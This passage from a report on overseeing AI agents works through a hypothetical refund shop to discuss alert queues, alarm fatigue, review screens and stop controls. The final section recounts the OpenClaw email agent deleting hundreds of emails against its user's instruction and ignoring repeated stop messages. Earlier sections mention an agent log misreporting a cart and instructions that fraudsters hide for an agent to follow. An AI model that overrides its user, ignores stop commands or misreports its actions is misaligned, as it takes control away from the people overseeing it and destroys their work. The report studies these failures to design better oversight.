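The shop can reduce the number of alerts, change the order of work, add staff or slow the agents. The table starts from two operators and 20 independent alerts an hour, and again leaves out non-responses.

| Change | Mean wait | Halts that come in time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 minutes | 56 percent |
| Half as many alerts | 30 seconds | 80 percent |
| Halt first, finish the checks later | 5 seconds | 86 percent |
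| A third operator | 26 seconds | 81 percent |
| Hold payouts for ten minutes instead of four | 3.2 minutes | 83 percent |

Halving the alerts does almost as much as hiring a third operator, and it also makes each remaining alert easier to take seriously. The safest way is to combine alerts that share a cause, so that one faulty update produces one alert with 20 batches attached. Another way is to have the operator approve an agent's whole plan instead of each step, as the coding agent Devin does, although the operator may not see a harmful step inside the plan. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) identifies a third approach, in which a person reviews only the actions that a program rates as risky. It was the only approach in the survey claimed to offer both high security and little fatigue, but none of the surveyed products used it.

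Raising the alert threshold also reduces the number of alerts, but some problems are then flagged later and others are missed. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, derive a rule for changing the threshold from minute to minute. It should rise as the backlog grows, because each new case delays all the others, and fall when the AI becomes less reliable, because more of its decisions need checking. When many agents fail together, the backlog grows while reliability falls, so the rule calls for raising and lowering the threshold at the same time. Wang and Rachev also prove that beyond a certain combination of workload and unreliability, no threshold can maintain safety without the queue growing endlessly. Their model is about congestion and assumes that reviewers don't tire.

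Changing the order of work costs the least. Operators spend most of the four minutes on follow-up checks after the halt, so an operator who interrupts those checks when a new alert arrives can halt the new batch almost at once. Two operators who work this way would do as well as four who finish each case before starting another. This calculation is too generous because it assumes that switching between cases takes no time and causes no mistakes. Honest customers in a halted batch would also wait longer for their money.

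When several alerts are waiting, the one with the least time left should usually come first. In a large burst this rule can fail badly, because operators may spend all their time on batches that pay out just before the operators finish with them. It works better if the screen moves a batch down the list once there is too little time left to act on it. Sometimes one case has to come first because others depend on it. Stanford CIS noted that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking one another, so clearing the street could mean freeing particular cars before others.

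More staff help most when alerts are independent. When alerts come in bursts, a permanent team large enough for the worst case would be idle nearly all the time, so the usual solution is a reserve. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for backup remote operators for catastrophic failures. A reserve that takes 15 minutes to log in could have helped Waymo, whose backlog built up over an hour, but would be too late for the shop, where operators typically have three minutes between the alert and the payout. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests rotating people between tasks to prevent fatigue, which may keep them alert but adds no capacity.

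*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes responding to a surge of requests by either narrowing the agents' permissions or requiring a second approver. A second approver may catch more mistakes but could make the backlog worse. In the shop, putting two people on every alert would turn 80 minutes of work an hour into 160. The two operators have only 120 minutes between them, so the queue would never clear. Narrowing the agents' permissions reduces the work.

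Of these measures, only slowing the agents still works when the burst is larger than anyone planned for. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that oversight can become overloaded faster than people can intervene. Waymo took nearly an hour to suspend its service after requests surged. An automatic limit can respond before a manager notices the problem. For example, the shop could make its software stop approving refunds whenever a certain number of alerts are waiting.

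That number has to be small. With two operators, an alert that arrives when both are busy waits two minutes on average, plus two more for each alert ahead of it. With one alert ahead, the average wait is four minutes, longer than the three that operators typically have after an alert, so the agents would have to pause as soon as a single alert was waiting. In the model, at 20 alerts an hour, at least one alert is waiting 36 percent of the time with two operators and 8 percent with three. Pausing would lower both figures somewhat, but if the agents still had to stop for close to a third of the day, there would be too many of them for two people to watch.

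## Alerts that are noticed and believed

An operator with no backlog can still miss an alert or assume it is another false one. An alert's form and wording mainly affect how soon people notice it and know what to do. Whether they believe it depends largely on how earlier alerts turned out.

### Sound, vision and vibration

People who are looking at something else can easily miss a visual-only warning. *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* (Weibull, Norell and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 80 drivers in a simulator. About 18 seconds before an ambulance caught up with them, half the drivers heard a spoken request to make way and half saw the same words on the instrument panel. Drivers who heard the alert held up the ambulance for an average of 3.4 seconds, compared with 5.4 seconds for those who saw it.

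A visual warning works better when it appears where the person is already looking. Ma, Li and Huang (2022), in *Evaluation of Multimodal and Multi-Staged Alerting Strategies for Forward Collision Warning Systems*, had 30 drivers follow a car that braked hard. The drivers reacted fastest when a tone, a seat vibration and visual warnings came together, but not significantly faster than with the vibration alone or with a head-up display, which shows the warning in the driver's view of the road. The drivers were already looking toward the head-up warning, like an operator who watches the alert screen all day and unlike one who is writing up a case in another window.

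There is stronger evidence for adding sound to a visual warning than for also adding vibration. *Influence of Multi-Modal Warning Interface on Takeover Efficiency of Autonomous High-Speed Train* reports that sound shortened takeover times but vibration did not. Results for cars are mixed. In *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) cite one study that favours combining vision, sound and vibration, and another that favours vision and sound alone.

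For the refund shop, a couple of seconds hardly matter. Cutting the operator's median response from 60 seconds to 58 would raise the share of timely halts, among alerts that get a response, from 87.8 percent to 88.5. A sound would help more by reaching an operator who would otherwise miss the alert. If it reduced non-responses from 5 percent to 2, the share of all bad batches halted in time would rise from 83.4 percent to 86. The driving studies can't show whether a sound would do this, because they mostly measured people who sat in front of the warning and did respond.

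### Colour

Colour alone has a weaker effect than designers might expect. El Jouhri, el Sharkawy and colleagues (2023), in *The influence of a color themed HMI on trust and take-over performance*, divided 45 drivers into three groups. All three heard the same sound when the car needed them to brake. Two of the groups also saw coloured lighting and a display with a brake pedal and the word "Brake", in red for one group and blue for the other.

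| Takeover request | Average reaction time | Takeovers completed without help from the automation |
|---|---|---|
| Sound only | 3.23 seconds | 7.5 percent |
| Sound, with red display and lighting | 2.81 seconds | 26 percent |
| Sound, with blue display and lighting | 3.08 seconds | 11 percent |

The red version cut reaction time by 0.42 seconds compared with sound alone. Drivers rated red lighting as much more urgent than blue, but the difference in reaction time between the two colours was not statistically significant. The gain may therefore have come from the lighting itself or the instruction to brake, rather than from the colour.

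Even with the red display, the automation had to brake in about three quarters of the takeovers, because it stepped in whenever a collision was less than two seconds away. Most participants thought they had handled the situation themselves. For each request, two or three drivers did not react, and the average reaction times leave them out.

### Warnings in two stages

A two-stage warning first tells people to pay attention and then tells them to act. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, drivers reacted faster with a preliminary warning five seconds before a predicted collision and a full warning at three seconds than with the full warning alone.

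The gap between the two stages of a warning affects how quickly people take over. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Time Intervals in Two-Stage Takeover Warning Systems*, had 32 drivers play Tetris on a phone while a simulated car drove itself. The drivers heard "attention please" and then, three, five, seven or nine seconds later, "take over please". They took over faster with gaps of five or seven seconds than with gaps of three or nine, and were best prepared with a gap of five. This is probably because three seconds is too short to put down a phone and look around, while after nine seconds attention may have drifted back to the game.

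A longer gap can still work if people use it to watch the road. In an experiment reported in *How Does Approaching a Lead Vehicle and Monitoring Request Affect Drivers’ Takeover*, drivers took about two seconds to look at the road after an unannounced takeover request. When a request to monitor the road came 30 seconds earlier, they mostly took half a second or less. The earlier request mostly moved the delay to before the takeover request, when it did no harm.

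The shop could issue a first alert when a batch starts to look odd and a second when the monitor rates a problem as more likely. The operator could open the batch after the first alert and be ready to halt it after the second. This would help only if the evidence builds up gradually. The first alert would need to be quieter, since most of the batches that trigger it would turn out to be harmless. The five-second gap would be too short here, because reading a batch takes longer than putting down a phone.

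### Wording

A longer message explains more but takes longer to deliver. Hsu, DeCastro and colleagues (2025), in *Timing the Message*, studied this tradeoff for spoken notifications, which take about 0.3 seconds per word. In their model, a person starts to react once the message has made clear what to do, even if the speaker hasn't finished. The person then acts after a reaction delay.

Researchers trained software to decide when to speak and what to say, and tested it on simulated people. Software that ignored how long people take to hear and respond to a message succeeded in 22 percent of spacecraft landings and 28 percent of motorway drives. Accounting for message length raised these figures to 94 and 87 percent, and also accounting for reaction delay raised them to 97 and 93 percent. But when the simulated people reacted much more slowly, even software trained for that delay succeeded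 in only about a tenth of landings. The percentages are weak evidence about human operators because no real people were tested and language models estimated how quickly people would understand each message.

An alert should state the action first and then the reason. Suppose the shop's spoken alert is "Halt payouts: thirty refunds went to accounts that share one address." The operator knows what to do after two words, or 0.6 seconds. With the reason first, the same instruction would arrive about three seconds later. Leaving out the reason would not let the operator act any sooner, and it might cause an overreaction. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a driver who hears only "Slow down!" and brakes so hard that the car behind hits theirs. Similarly, an operator who hears only "Halt" might stop every payout in the shop.

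The instruction also has to suit the monitor's accuracy. "Halt" is reasonable if halting delays honest customers by a few minutes. If it delays them by a day and the alert is usually wrong, the operator will soon stop trusting it, and "Check this batch before 14:32" would be better.

### When most alerts are false

Most alerts about rare events are false, even with a good monitor. If one in 200 of the shop's batches is bad and 5 percent of harmless batches trigger an alert, only about one alert in 11 is real. Designers accept this many false alarms because they set thresholds low to avoid missing anything dangerous. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that frequent false alarms lower people's trust, which makes them respond more slowly and less often. Researchers call this the cry wolf effect.

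A single false alarm can slow people's response to the next real alert if the false alarm comes first. In Weibull and colleagues' experiment, drivers who received a false alert before their first real one held up the ambulance for 8.5 seconds, against 1.6 seconds for drivers whose first alert was real. By the next real alert, when both groups had seen one false alert and at least one real one, the difference was no longer significant. The analysis excluded eight extreme measurements out of 160, which may have hidden some of the slowest responses. Still, the result suggests that a shop should fix its monitor's most obvious false alarms before operators start using it, because their first impression will affect how they treat the next alert.

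People may stop using alerts altogether as false alarms become more common. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, Song and Wolfe (2026) showed drivers short dashcam videos and asked them to report hazards. When every video contained a hazard, a beep half a second before it appeared helped 46 drivers find it about 0.4 seconds sooner. In a second experiment with 48 drivers, half of the videos were harmless and some beeps were false. The beeps gave no measurable benefit, even in the group where 80 percent of beeps were correct.

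The drivers in the second experiment identified about 93 percent of hazards correctly, so the beeps could not help much. Some earlier simulator studies found that warnings still helped when more than a fifth were false. Song and Wolfe point out that participants in several earlier studies heard eight false alarms or fewer, while theirs heard at least 20. If the number of false alarms matters as well as the proportion, the shop has a problem, because at 20 alerts an hour its operators would see about 18 false ones.

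In older experiments that Weibull and colleagues review, people tended to answer alarms about as often as the alarms were right. If 60 percent were right, they answered roughly 60 percent. About a tenth of participants in one experiment instead answered every alarm or none, which they said let them concentrate on their main task. An operator who matched responses to the reliability of the shop's alerts would ignore about ten in 11, including most of the real ones. But operators can often tell which alerts are real, unlike the typical participant in these experiments.

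### What nurses do

Hospital nurses have worked with unreliable alarms for decades. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. Of the alarms about patients' conditions, only 13 percent in intensive care and 1 percent on an ordinary ward called for action. The researchers then timed how long nurses outside the room took to check on the patient after a potentially critical alarm.

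| Alarms needing no action in the previous two hours | Intensive care, median | Intensive care, 90th percentile | Ward, median | Ward, 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 1.6 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 9.8 minutes | 25.0 minutes |
| 30 to 79 | 6.3 minutes | 22.5 minutes | 11.6 minutes | 44.6 minutes |
| 80 or more | 16.0 minutes | 32.0 minutes | 8.3 minutes | 63.8 minutes |

In intensive care, the median response time rose tenfold. On the ward, the median hardly changed, but the slowest responses became far slower. In a curve fitted to the ward data, the typical response took 7.7 minutes after few such alarms and 15.6 minutes after many. If the median response time of the shop's operator similarly doubled, from 60 seconds to 120, the share of timely halts would fall from 88 percent to 67 percent.

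That may exaggerate the effect of false alarms. The study was too small to adjust for workload, and a patient whose monitor sounds constantly may also keep the nurse busy. A larger study at the same hospital, with 38 nurses and 551 hours of video, found no link between response time and the number of unnecessary alarms in the previous two hours. In that study, responses became about 15 percent slower with each hour of a shift, from 6.1 minutes in the second hour to 14.1 in the eighth. Nurses with less than a year of experience responded faster than their colleagues, according to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* One explanation is that distrust builds up over years, in which case a two-hour count would not detect it.

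The same nurses took seven minutes on average to answer an alarm, but less than one minute when the alarm needed action. They were evidently good at guessing which alarms mattered. *Nurses failed to respond to nearly 70% of alarms in pediatric unit*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes another study, in which nine nurses chose not to respond to 67 percent of alarms. Their most common reason was that the situation looked reassuring, for example because a medical team was already in the room.

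So false alarms do less harm when people have another way to tell which alerts are real. A nurse knows the patient, but the shop's operator may know only what the screen shows about a batch. Context can also mislead, because an operator who has learned to skip reassuring batches will skip one that looks reassuring because an agent has labelled it a product recall.

Clear severity levels seem to help people respond quickly to the most important alerts. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) collected 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments over two months. Staff confirmed severe alarms after a median of 11 seconds and less severe ones after 132 seconds. An extra 100 alarms an hour was associated with an added delay of less than one second for severe alarms but about 21 seconds for less severe ones.

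Staff can confirm an alarm without helping the patient, and less severe alarms stop on their own if the patient recovers, so staff have less reason to confirm them. But the pattern still supports a separate sound for the shop's most urgent alerts, provided that the sound stays rare.

### Alarm floods and the industrial rules

Refineries and chemical plants had this problem long before AI agents existed. On 24 July 1994, an explosion damaged the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that two operators had faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. Engineers call it an alarm flood when alarms arrive faster than anyone can deal with them, often because one fault sets off many others. Operators then can't find the important alarms, even though they are still on the screen.

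Three documents set out how the process industries try to prevent alarm floods. ISA-18.2 is the American standard for managing alarms, IEC 62682 is its international counterpart, and EEMUA 191 is a guide from a British-based association of industrial equipment users. All three define an alarm as a signal that something abnormal requires a timely response from the operator. A signal should not be an alarm if the operator has nothing to do in response, or no time to do it.

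Before an alarm goes into service, a team records its likely cause, what will happen if nobody acts, what the operator should do and how long the operator has to do it. The standards also set approximate limits. An average of six alarms an hour for each operator is very likely to be acceptable, and 12 an hour is about the most one person can manage. More than ten alarms in ten minutes counts as a flood, and a plant should spend less than 1 percent of its time in one.

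At 20 alerts an hour, the shop's two operators get ten each, which is within the upper limit, but at 27 an hour they get 13.5 each, which exceeds it. Waiting times still need to be calculated separately, because the ceilings don't account for how long each alert takes to handle. If each alert takes four minutes, 12 an hour would occupy 80 percent of an operator's time and cause long waits. Hospitals regularly exceed the ceilings. The two larger Swedish emergency departments, for example, had 17 or 18 alarms an hour for each nurse.

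### Applying the rules to AI agents

A refinery alarm can identify a physical condition, such as high pressure in a particular tank, and give a short list of causes and a valve to open. An alert about an AI agent often has no such list. An agent that approves thirty unusual refunds may have misread a policy, received faulty data or followed instructions that a fraudster hid in a message. The monitor may produce only a risk score.

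The shop can still define the action, because halting the batch prevents the loss whatever the cause. But the alert needs to include the observation that triggered it, such as the shared address, because a score of 0.87 alone gives the operator nothing to check when deciding whether to halt.

Going through possible alerts one by one, the shop might decide as follows.

| What the monitor detects | What someone can do, and how fast | Decision |
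|---|---|---|
| Thirty refunds to accounts that share an address | The operator can halt the batch, typically within 180 seconds | Alert the operator |
| An agent tries to delete the customer database | The operator can do nothing in the few seconds available | Block the action automatically |
| Refunds are slightly higher than last week | A manager can compare them with sales over several days | Put it in a daily report |
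| The monitor can't read a batch | A technician can repair the monitor while the shop holds the payout | Alert the technician |

PocketOS's deletion would fall in the second row. Knight Capital's 97 emails would not count as alarms under these rules, because the firm had not designed them to prompt action. The last row matters because technical faults can cause most alarms. In the Swedish departments, they caused 85 percent, for example when a sensor came loose.

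Fitting alert limits to each agent can also make alerts fewer and better. For example, an agent that refunds furniture could have a higher limit than one that refunds socks. Johansson and colleagues cite hospital studies in which adjusting alarm limits and preparing patients' skin to prevent sensor faults together cut heart-related alarms by 9 to 50 percent. The staff they interviewed wanted to fit limits to individual patients but said this rarely happened.

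Another common remedy is to raise the alarm only if a problem persists. In *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*, a study of a newborn unit in Kenya, 87 percent of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less, so a 30-second wait would have prevented most of them. In the shop, the same wait would reduce the median time available from 180 seconds to 150 and the share of timely halts from 88 percent to 83. It would prevent few false alarms, since a suspicious batch doesn't become normal by itself.

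### Signs of a failing alert channel

An alert channel usually fails gradually, and average response times can look normal while it does. The ward nurses' data suggest that the slowest tenth of responses is worth tracking, because those times can double while the median stays the same.

Very fast responses can be a warning too, because operators who acknowledge alerts in two seconds can't have opened the batch. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, a study of intensive care nurses, counted a response as ineffective if the nurse silenced, delayed, ignored or switched off an alarm without investigating its cause. The share of ineffective responses fell from 61 percent to 53 percent after the nurses received a manual on handling alarms.

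Unclear responsibility is harder to see in a log. Johansson and colleagues interviewed 20 staff, and nearly all felt that the whole team shared responsibility for alarms. One physician described alarms that kept sounding because each person thought they were somebody else's problem. If both of the shop's operators see every alert but neither is assigned to handle it, each may reasonably assume that the other is doing so.

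Other signs are that one rule or agent produces most of the alerts, that the same alert keeps returning after operators have dismissed it, or that operators can't explain what they should do in response to a particular alert. A rising share of dismissals could mean that the monitor is getting worse or that operators have stopped looking at the alerts, and the only way to find out which is to check the dismissed batches.

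In the last stage, people switch the alerts off. *A Framework for Selecting and Assessing Wearable Sensors* recounts how three fishermen drowned off Scotland in April 2016 when their trawler flooded. The crew had disabled the flood alarm because false alarms kept waking them. An operator at the shop could do the same by muting a browser tab, and the software would still record every alert as delivered.

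## Screens and stop controls that shorten the decision

After noticing an alert and believing it, an operator still has to decide what to do. At the refund shop, this decision probably takes up most of the 60-second median response, because the operator has to open the batch, work out what the agent did and judge whether to halt it. A better screen can shorten that work, but experiments with AI agents suggest that it often doesn't lead to better decisions.

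### What the operator needs to see

The operator needs to know what the agent is doing, why the monitor flagged it, what will happen if nobody acts, how long is left and what each control will do. For the thirty suspicious refunds, the screen could show this:

| What the operator needs to know | What the screen shows |
|---|---|
| What the agent is doing | Agent 12 approved 30 refunds, worth $1,500 in total |
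| Why the monitor flagged it | All 30 accounts share one address, and the warehouse received no returns from them |
| What happens if nobody acts | The money leaves, and the shop can't recall it |
| How long is left | 2 minutes 40 seconds, until 14:32:10 |
| What each control does | "Halt batch" holds these 30 refunds and no others, and the operator can release them later |

The first line should come from the payment system's records, because an agent's description of its own work can be wrong. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched people use Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web for its user. When one participant added side dishes to a pizza order, the agent's log listed three items in the cart. The participant believed the log, but the browser showed only two items.

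The second line has to distinguish evidence of a problem from missing evidence. An operator who reads "The warehouse received no returns" has a reason to halt the batch, but "The warehouse records didn't load" is only a reason to look further. Showing both messages as a red warning hides this difference from the operator.

If payout times vary, the countdown should run to the earliest plausible payout. If it ran to the median payout time, half the payouts would go through before it reached zero.

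Wang and colleagues also ask what the agent carries into its next task, a question designers can easily forget. If the shop's agent still misreads the refund policy after a halt, it may approve the same refunds again a minute later.

### Quicker reviews that catch no more errors

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three experiments, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants gave Magentic-UI three tasks at once, and the ordinary screen listed every step with summaries in between. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had estimated a youth price it couldn't find, and only three participants noticed.

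The second experiment compared three ways to summarise a finished task. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants realised this 39 percent of the time with a flowchart of its steps, 52 percent with a short text linked to evidence, and 65 percent with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The checklist was the slowest, at about 525 seconds per answer compared with 390 for each of the others. These figures are rough because each summary came with different tasks. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's steps looked reasonable, and a flowchart shows little except the steps.

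In the last experiment, the researchers linked the checklist to the full log and asked 12 new people to judge eight answers each, half of them with the ordinary screen. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants who spotted a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with the new screen and 271 with the ordinary one. Overall accuracy rose only from 73 to 77 percent.

Going by the published averages, participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either screen. Accuracy was slightly higher with the new screen only because they rejected fewer correct answers. When they missed an error, they were also more confident with the new screen, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. Green check marks may have contributed, because the screen showed one whenever the agent's log recorded a requirement as met, even if the log was wrong. With so few participants, the time saving could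 be due to chance.

In the refund shop, a 15 percent faster median response would raise the share of timely halts from 88 to 91 percent. If the operators recognised only 54 percent of bad batches, as these participants did with wrong answers, the faster screen would raise the share of bad batches stopped from 45 to 47 percent, after allowing for 5 percent non-response. Recognising 65 percent of bad batches at the old speed would raise that share from 45 to 54 percent.

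*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) measured time and error detection in programming. Thirty-six people each completed six tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. The instructions had warned participants that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where it remained. Some of the extra time probably went on the repair itself, but a manager who measured only speed would have preferred the reviews that left the defect in place.

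In 65 of the 71 cases where participants failed, they did at least one check beyond the required one. But 23 of these reviews were general, such as asking the agent to check its own code. In one task, the agent had to total a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In another five cases, participants produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it. Participants rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 79 percent of the cases they got wrong.

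After the first three tasks, participants saw their results, and the share of hidden defects they fixed then rose from 28 to 51 percent. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but their checks were better targeted. An alert can help target checks by specifying what to examine, so "compare these 30 refunds with the warehouse records" is more useful than "review this batch". Knowledge of the work also mattered. Beginners in the programming language fixed 17 percent of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 percent, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

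Sometimes people stop an agent in time without understanding the problem. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 22 people on web pages with manipulative designs, such as a consent box that is already ticked. Each person did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of OpenAI's agent Operator doing eight others, which they could pause or skip to the end. They avoided the manipulation more often when watching than when working alone for ten of the 16 designs, equally often for four and less often for two. For boxes ticked in advance, the avoidance rate was 33 percent when working alone and 80 percent when watching.

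Many watchers ended the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected. Watchers also noticed less manipulation, reporting none 66 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent when they worked alone. Some looked only at the product the agent had picked. Thirteen of the 22 had to guess why the agent made its choices, because the screen showed its actions without clear reasons.

This is encouraging for stop controls, but the experiment favored people who stop early. Every task contained a manipulation, so no one could stop a harmless task by mistake. Part of the improvement may also be due to Operator, which had avoided more manipulations than the other agents in an earlier test.

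In a three-month study of university tutors, Faas and colleagues tested six changes to the tutors' screen during the final weeks and used workshops and questionnaires to find out how the work felt. A filter that let tutors choose which conversations to review made the task less monotonous, and a feature for sharing conversations gave them a sense of working together. Less boredom might well keep people attentive, but the study did not measure speed or whether the tutors caught more errors.

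| Study | People | Time | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, last experiment | 12 | Found errors 15 percent faster with the new screen | Caught 13 of 24 with either screen |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 | 10.8 minutes when they fixed the defect, 5.8 when they didn't | Fixed 28 of 71 |
| Tang and colleagues | 22 | Not measured | Avoided more manipulations but noticed fewer |
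| Faas and colleagues | 8 | Not measured | Not measured |

None of these people had to stop a live agent before a deadline, and they may have faced easier problems than real operators will. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) surveyed 73 experienced users for *Babysitting AI Agents* and found that the failures people considered most severe were also those they considered hardest to notice. These are opinions about described scenarios, but they give designers another reason not to rely on operators to spot serious problems in a log unaided. People who had already experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice, so showing operators examples may help.

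### Should the screen slow people down?

A screen that makes approval easier could do harm if people accept plausible work too readily. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that overseeing agents wears down the skills that oversight requires, and that designers should deliberately add friction. Operators might have to record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. At high-stakes moments, the screen might display the question "What assumption does this approval rest on?" Mitchell and her co-authors expect that better explanations won't be enough, since people rarely read them closely and may trust a wrong answer more when it comes with an explanation. The misplaced confidence in Grunde-McLaughlin's last experiment fits this view.

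An emergency stop should take effect before the operator has to explain it. If the shop's operator had to spend a minute explaining each halt first, the median response time would double and a third of the halts would come too late.

Approving should be slow and stopping should be fast, but this rule works only under several conditions. The two controls don't have to work the same way, and a wrong halt in the shop costs far less than a wrong payout. The experiment with manipulative web pages also suggests that stopping on a suspicion can be useful even when people can't explain it.

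Friction on approval works only if nothing happens until someone approves. In the shop, a batch pays out whether or not the operator approves it, so an operator who finds the question tedious can let the countdown run out and get the same result as approving. Flagged batches therefore have to wait for an answer, which puts the operator in the loop for those batches and leaves them on the loop for the rest.

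Slow approvals also delay the response to other alerts. Suppose each alert takes four minutes to handle, and operators must spend another minute writing a reason before they release a batch. With two operators and 20 alerts an hour, the mean wait would rise from 3.2 minutes to 11.4. At 27 alerts an hour, the queue would never clear. If only one batch in five required a reason, the mean wait at 20 alerts an hour would rise to 4.0 minutes. Operators could avoid most of this delay by making new halts before they finish writing the reason.

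Slowness doesn't guarantee better judgment either. The programmers who relied on general checks were already doing extra work, and operators who must enter a reason could type "looks fine" thirty times a day. A question about one specific fact, such as the number of returns in the warehouse records, is harder to answer without looking. Some friction also adds almost no time. The shop's screen could show the shared address before the agent's explanation, so that operators form a view before they read about a product recall.

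Adding friction to repeated approvals works poorly because each approval covers too little. Huang (2026) points out in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* that a user can approve 47 reasonable steps without seeing where they lead. Mitchell and her co-authors suggest letting the agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing all of its changes together. This gives people fewer decisions and more context for each one, as long as nothing in the unit takes effect before the review.

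Stopping an agent abruptly can also do harm. An agent halfway through moving customer records may leave some of them in neither database. A shop-wide shutdown during a holiday sale could cost more than a bad batch. A single press should be enough for a halt that the operator can easily reverse. A command that ends every agent and discards unfinished work should require confirmation, as long as a quick pause is available beside it.

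The amount of friction should therefore depend on how hard a choice is to reverse and how much is at stake, whether the choice is to approve or to stop. *Morae* (2025) supports part of this. It describes an agent that pauses by itself when its user has a choice to make. The researchers tried it with blind and low-vision users, who wanted an immediate pause at some steps and no interruption at routine ones. The researchers propose scoring each step, so that the agent pauses more readily at a payment than when it scrolls down a page.

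No experiment described here tested friction on people working against a deadline, so the case for it rests on research into other kinds of decisions. Mitchell and her co-authors also acknowledge early evidence that people dislike systems that reduce their overreliance. An operator who resents the friction may find a way around it.

### Pause, stop, undo and narrower permissions

Wang and colleagues found that users of AI agents can typically hand over authority or shut the agent down, but have almost no controls in between. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends controls that escalate from slowing an agent down and pausing it, to cutting it off from other systems, to shutting it down. It also recommends a way to redirect an agent without ending its whole task. Four participants in the first Magentic-UI experiment wanted something similar, because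 the screen let them accept or reject the agent's proposal but not suggest another.

In the refund shop, the controls might work as follows.

| Control | What it does | What it doesn't do | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt batch | Holds the 30 refunds before payment | Stop the agent from approving more | Release the batch |
| Pause agent | Stops the agent from starting new work | Hold refunds it has already approved | Resume |
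| Narrow permissions | Removes the agent's right to approve refunds | Stop it from answering customers | Restore the right |
| Undo | Cancels approved refunds before payment | Bring back money that has left | Approve the refunds again |
| Stop everything | Ends all agents and holds all payouts | Repair earlier damage | Restart and check each task |

"Pause agent" is the dangerous option here because it sounds like the right response to a misbehaving agent. If an operator pressed it and did nothing else, the agent would stop but the thirty refunds would still go through. The screen for this alert should put "Halt batch" first and offer to pause the agent afterwards.

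A pause has to be easy to reverse, or people won't use it. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) contrasts an emergency stop, which shuts a system down, with an intervention that leaves it ready in the background. When an emergency stop means a slow, costly restart, people tend to avoid it and let the process run. The paper recommends putting the resume function on the same control as the intervention.

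*Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025) describes a working version, a tool for prototyping agent interfaces, whose pause button suspends the agent and records what the user does in the meantime. A separate cancel button ends the run. In one example, a user pauses the agent, adds a cappuccino to her order by hand and can then let the agent continue from the changed page. If an agent resumed from the page as it was before the pause, it might order a second cappuccino or, in the shop, approve a batch that the operator had just rejected.

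Designers also have to decide what happens to an action that is already under way. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) lists three possibilities: abort at once, finish the current step, or roll back what the agent has done. Finishing the step is safer for the half-moved customer records, but it would not help if the step is a single command that deletes a database, because finishing it does the damage. If the payment system sends the thirty refunds one after another, aborting after the twelfth stops the other eighteen, and the screen should show that twelve were sent.

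An undo button is useful only while the action can be reversed, which in the shop means while the money is still in the account. After that, the button should disappear or change its label to "Ask customers to return the money", so that nobody lets a payout through thinking they can take it back.

Narrowing an agent's permissions takes longer to set up than asking it to behave differently, but it works regardless of how the agent interprets its instructions. For example, the payment system can reject every refund from Agent 12. The operator can leave that restriction in place for hours while someone investigates, and customers still get answers to their questions.

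### The stop messages that an email agent ignored

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI safety research at Meta, used an agent called OpenClaw to sort her email. OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through messaging apps. Yue had told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she said so, but it started deleting messages anyway. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an incident database entry, reports the loss of hundreds of emails.

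Her screenshots, reproduced by Willison (2026), show that at 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 she told it to stop, and at 6:03 she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent went on running commands. According to *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026), she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on.

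Yue noticed the problem, understood it and gave the right order within about a minute of her first question, so by that measure she responded quickly. The time required kept growing because her order had no effect and she could not reach the control that worked.

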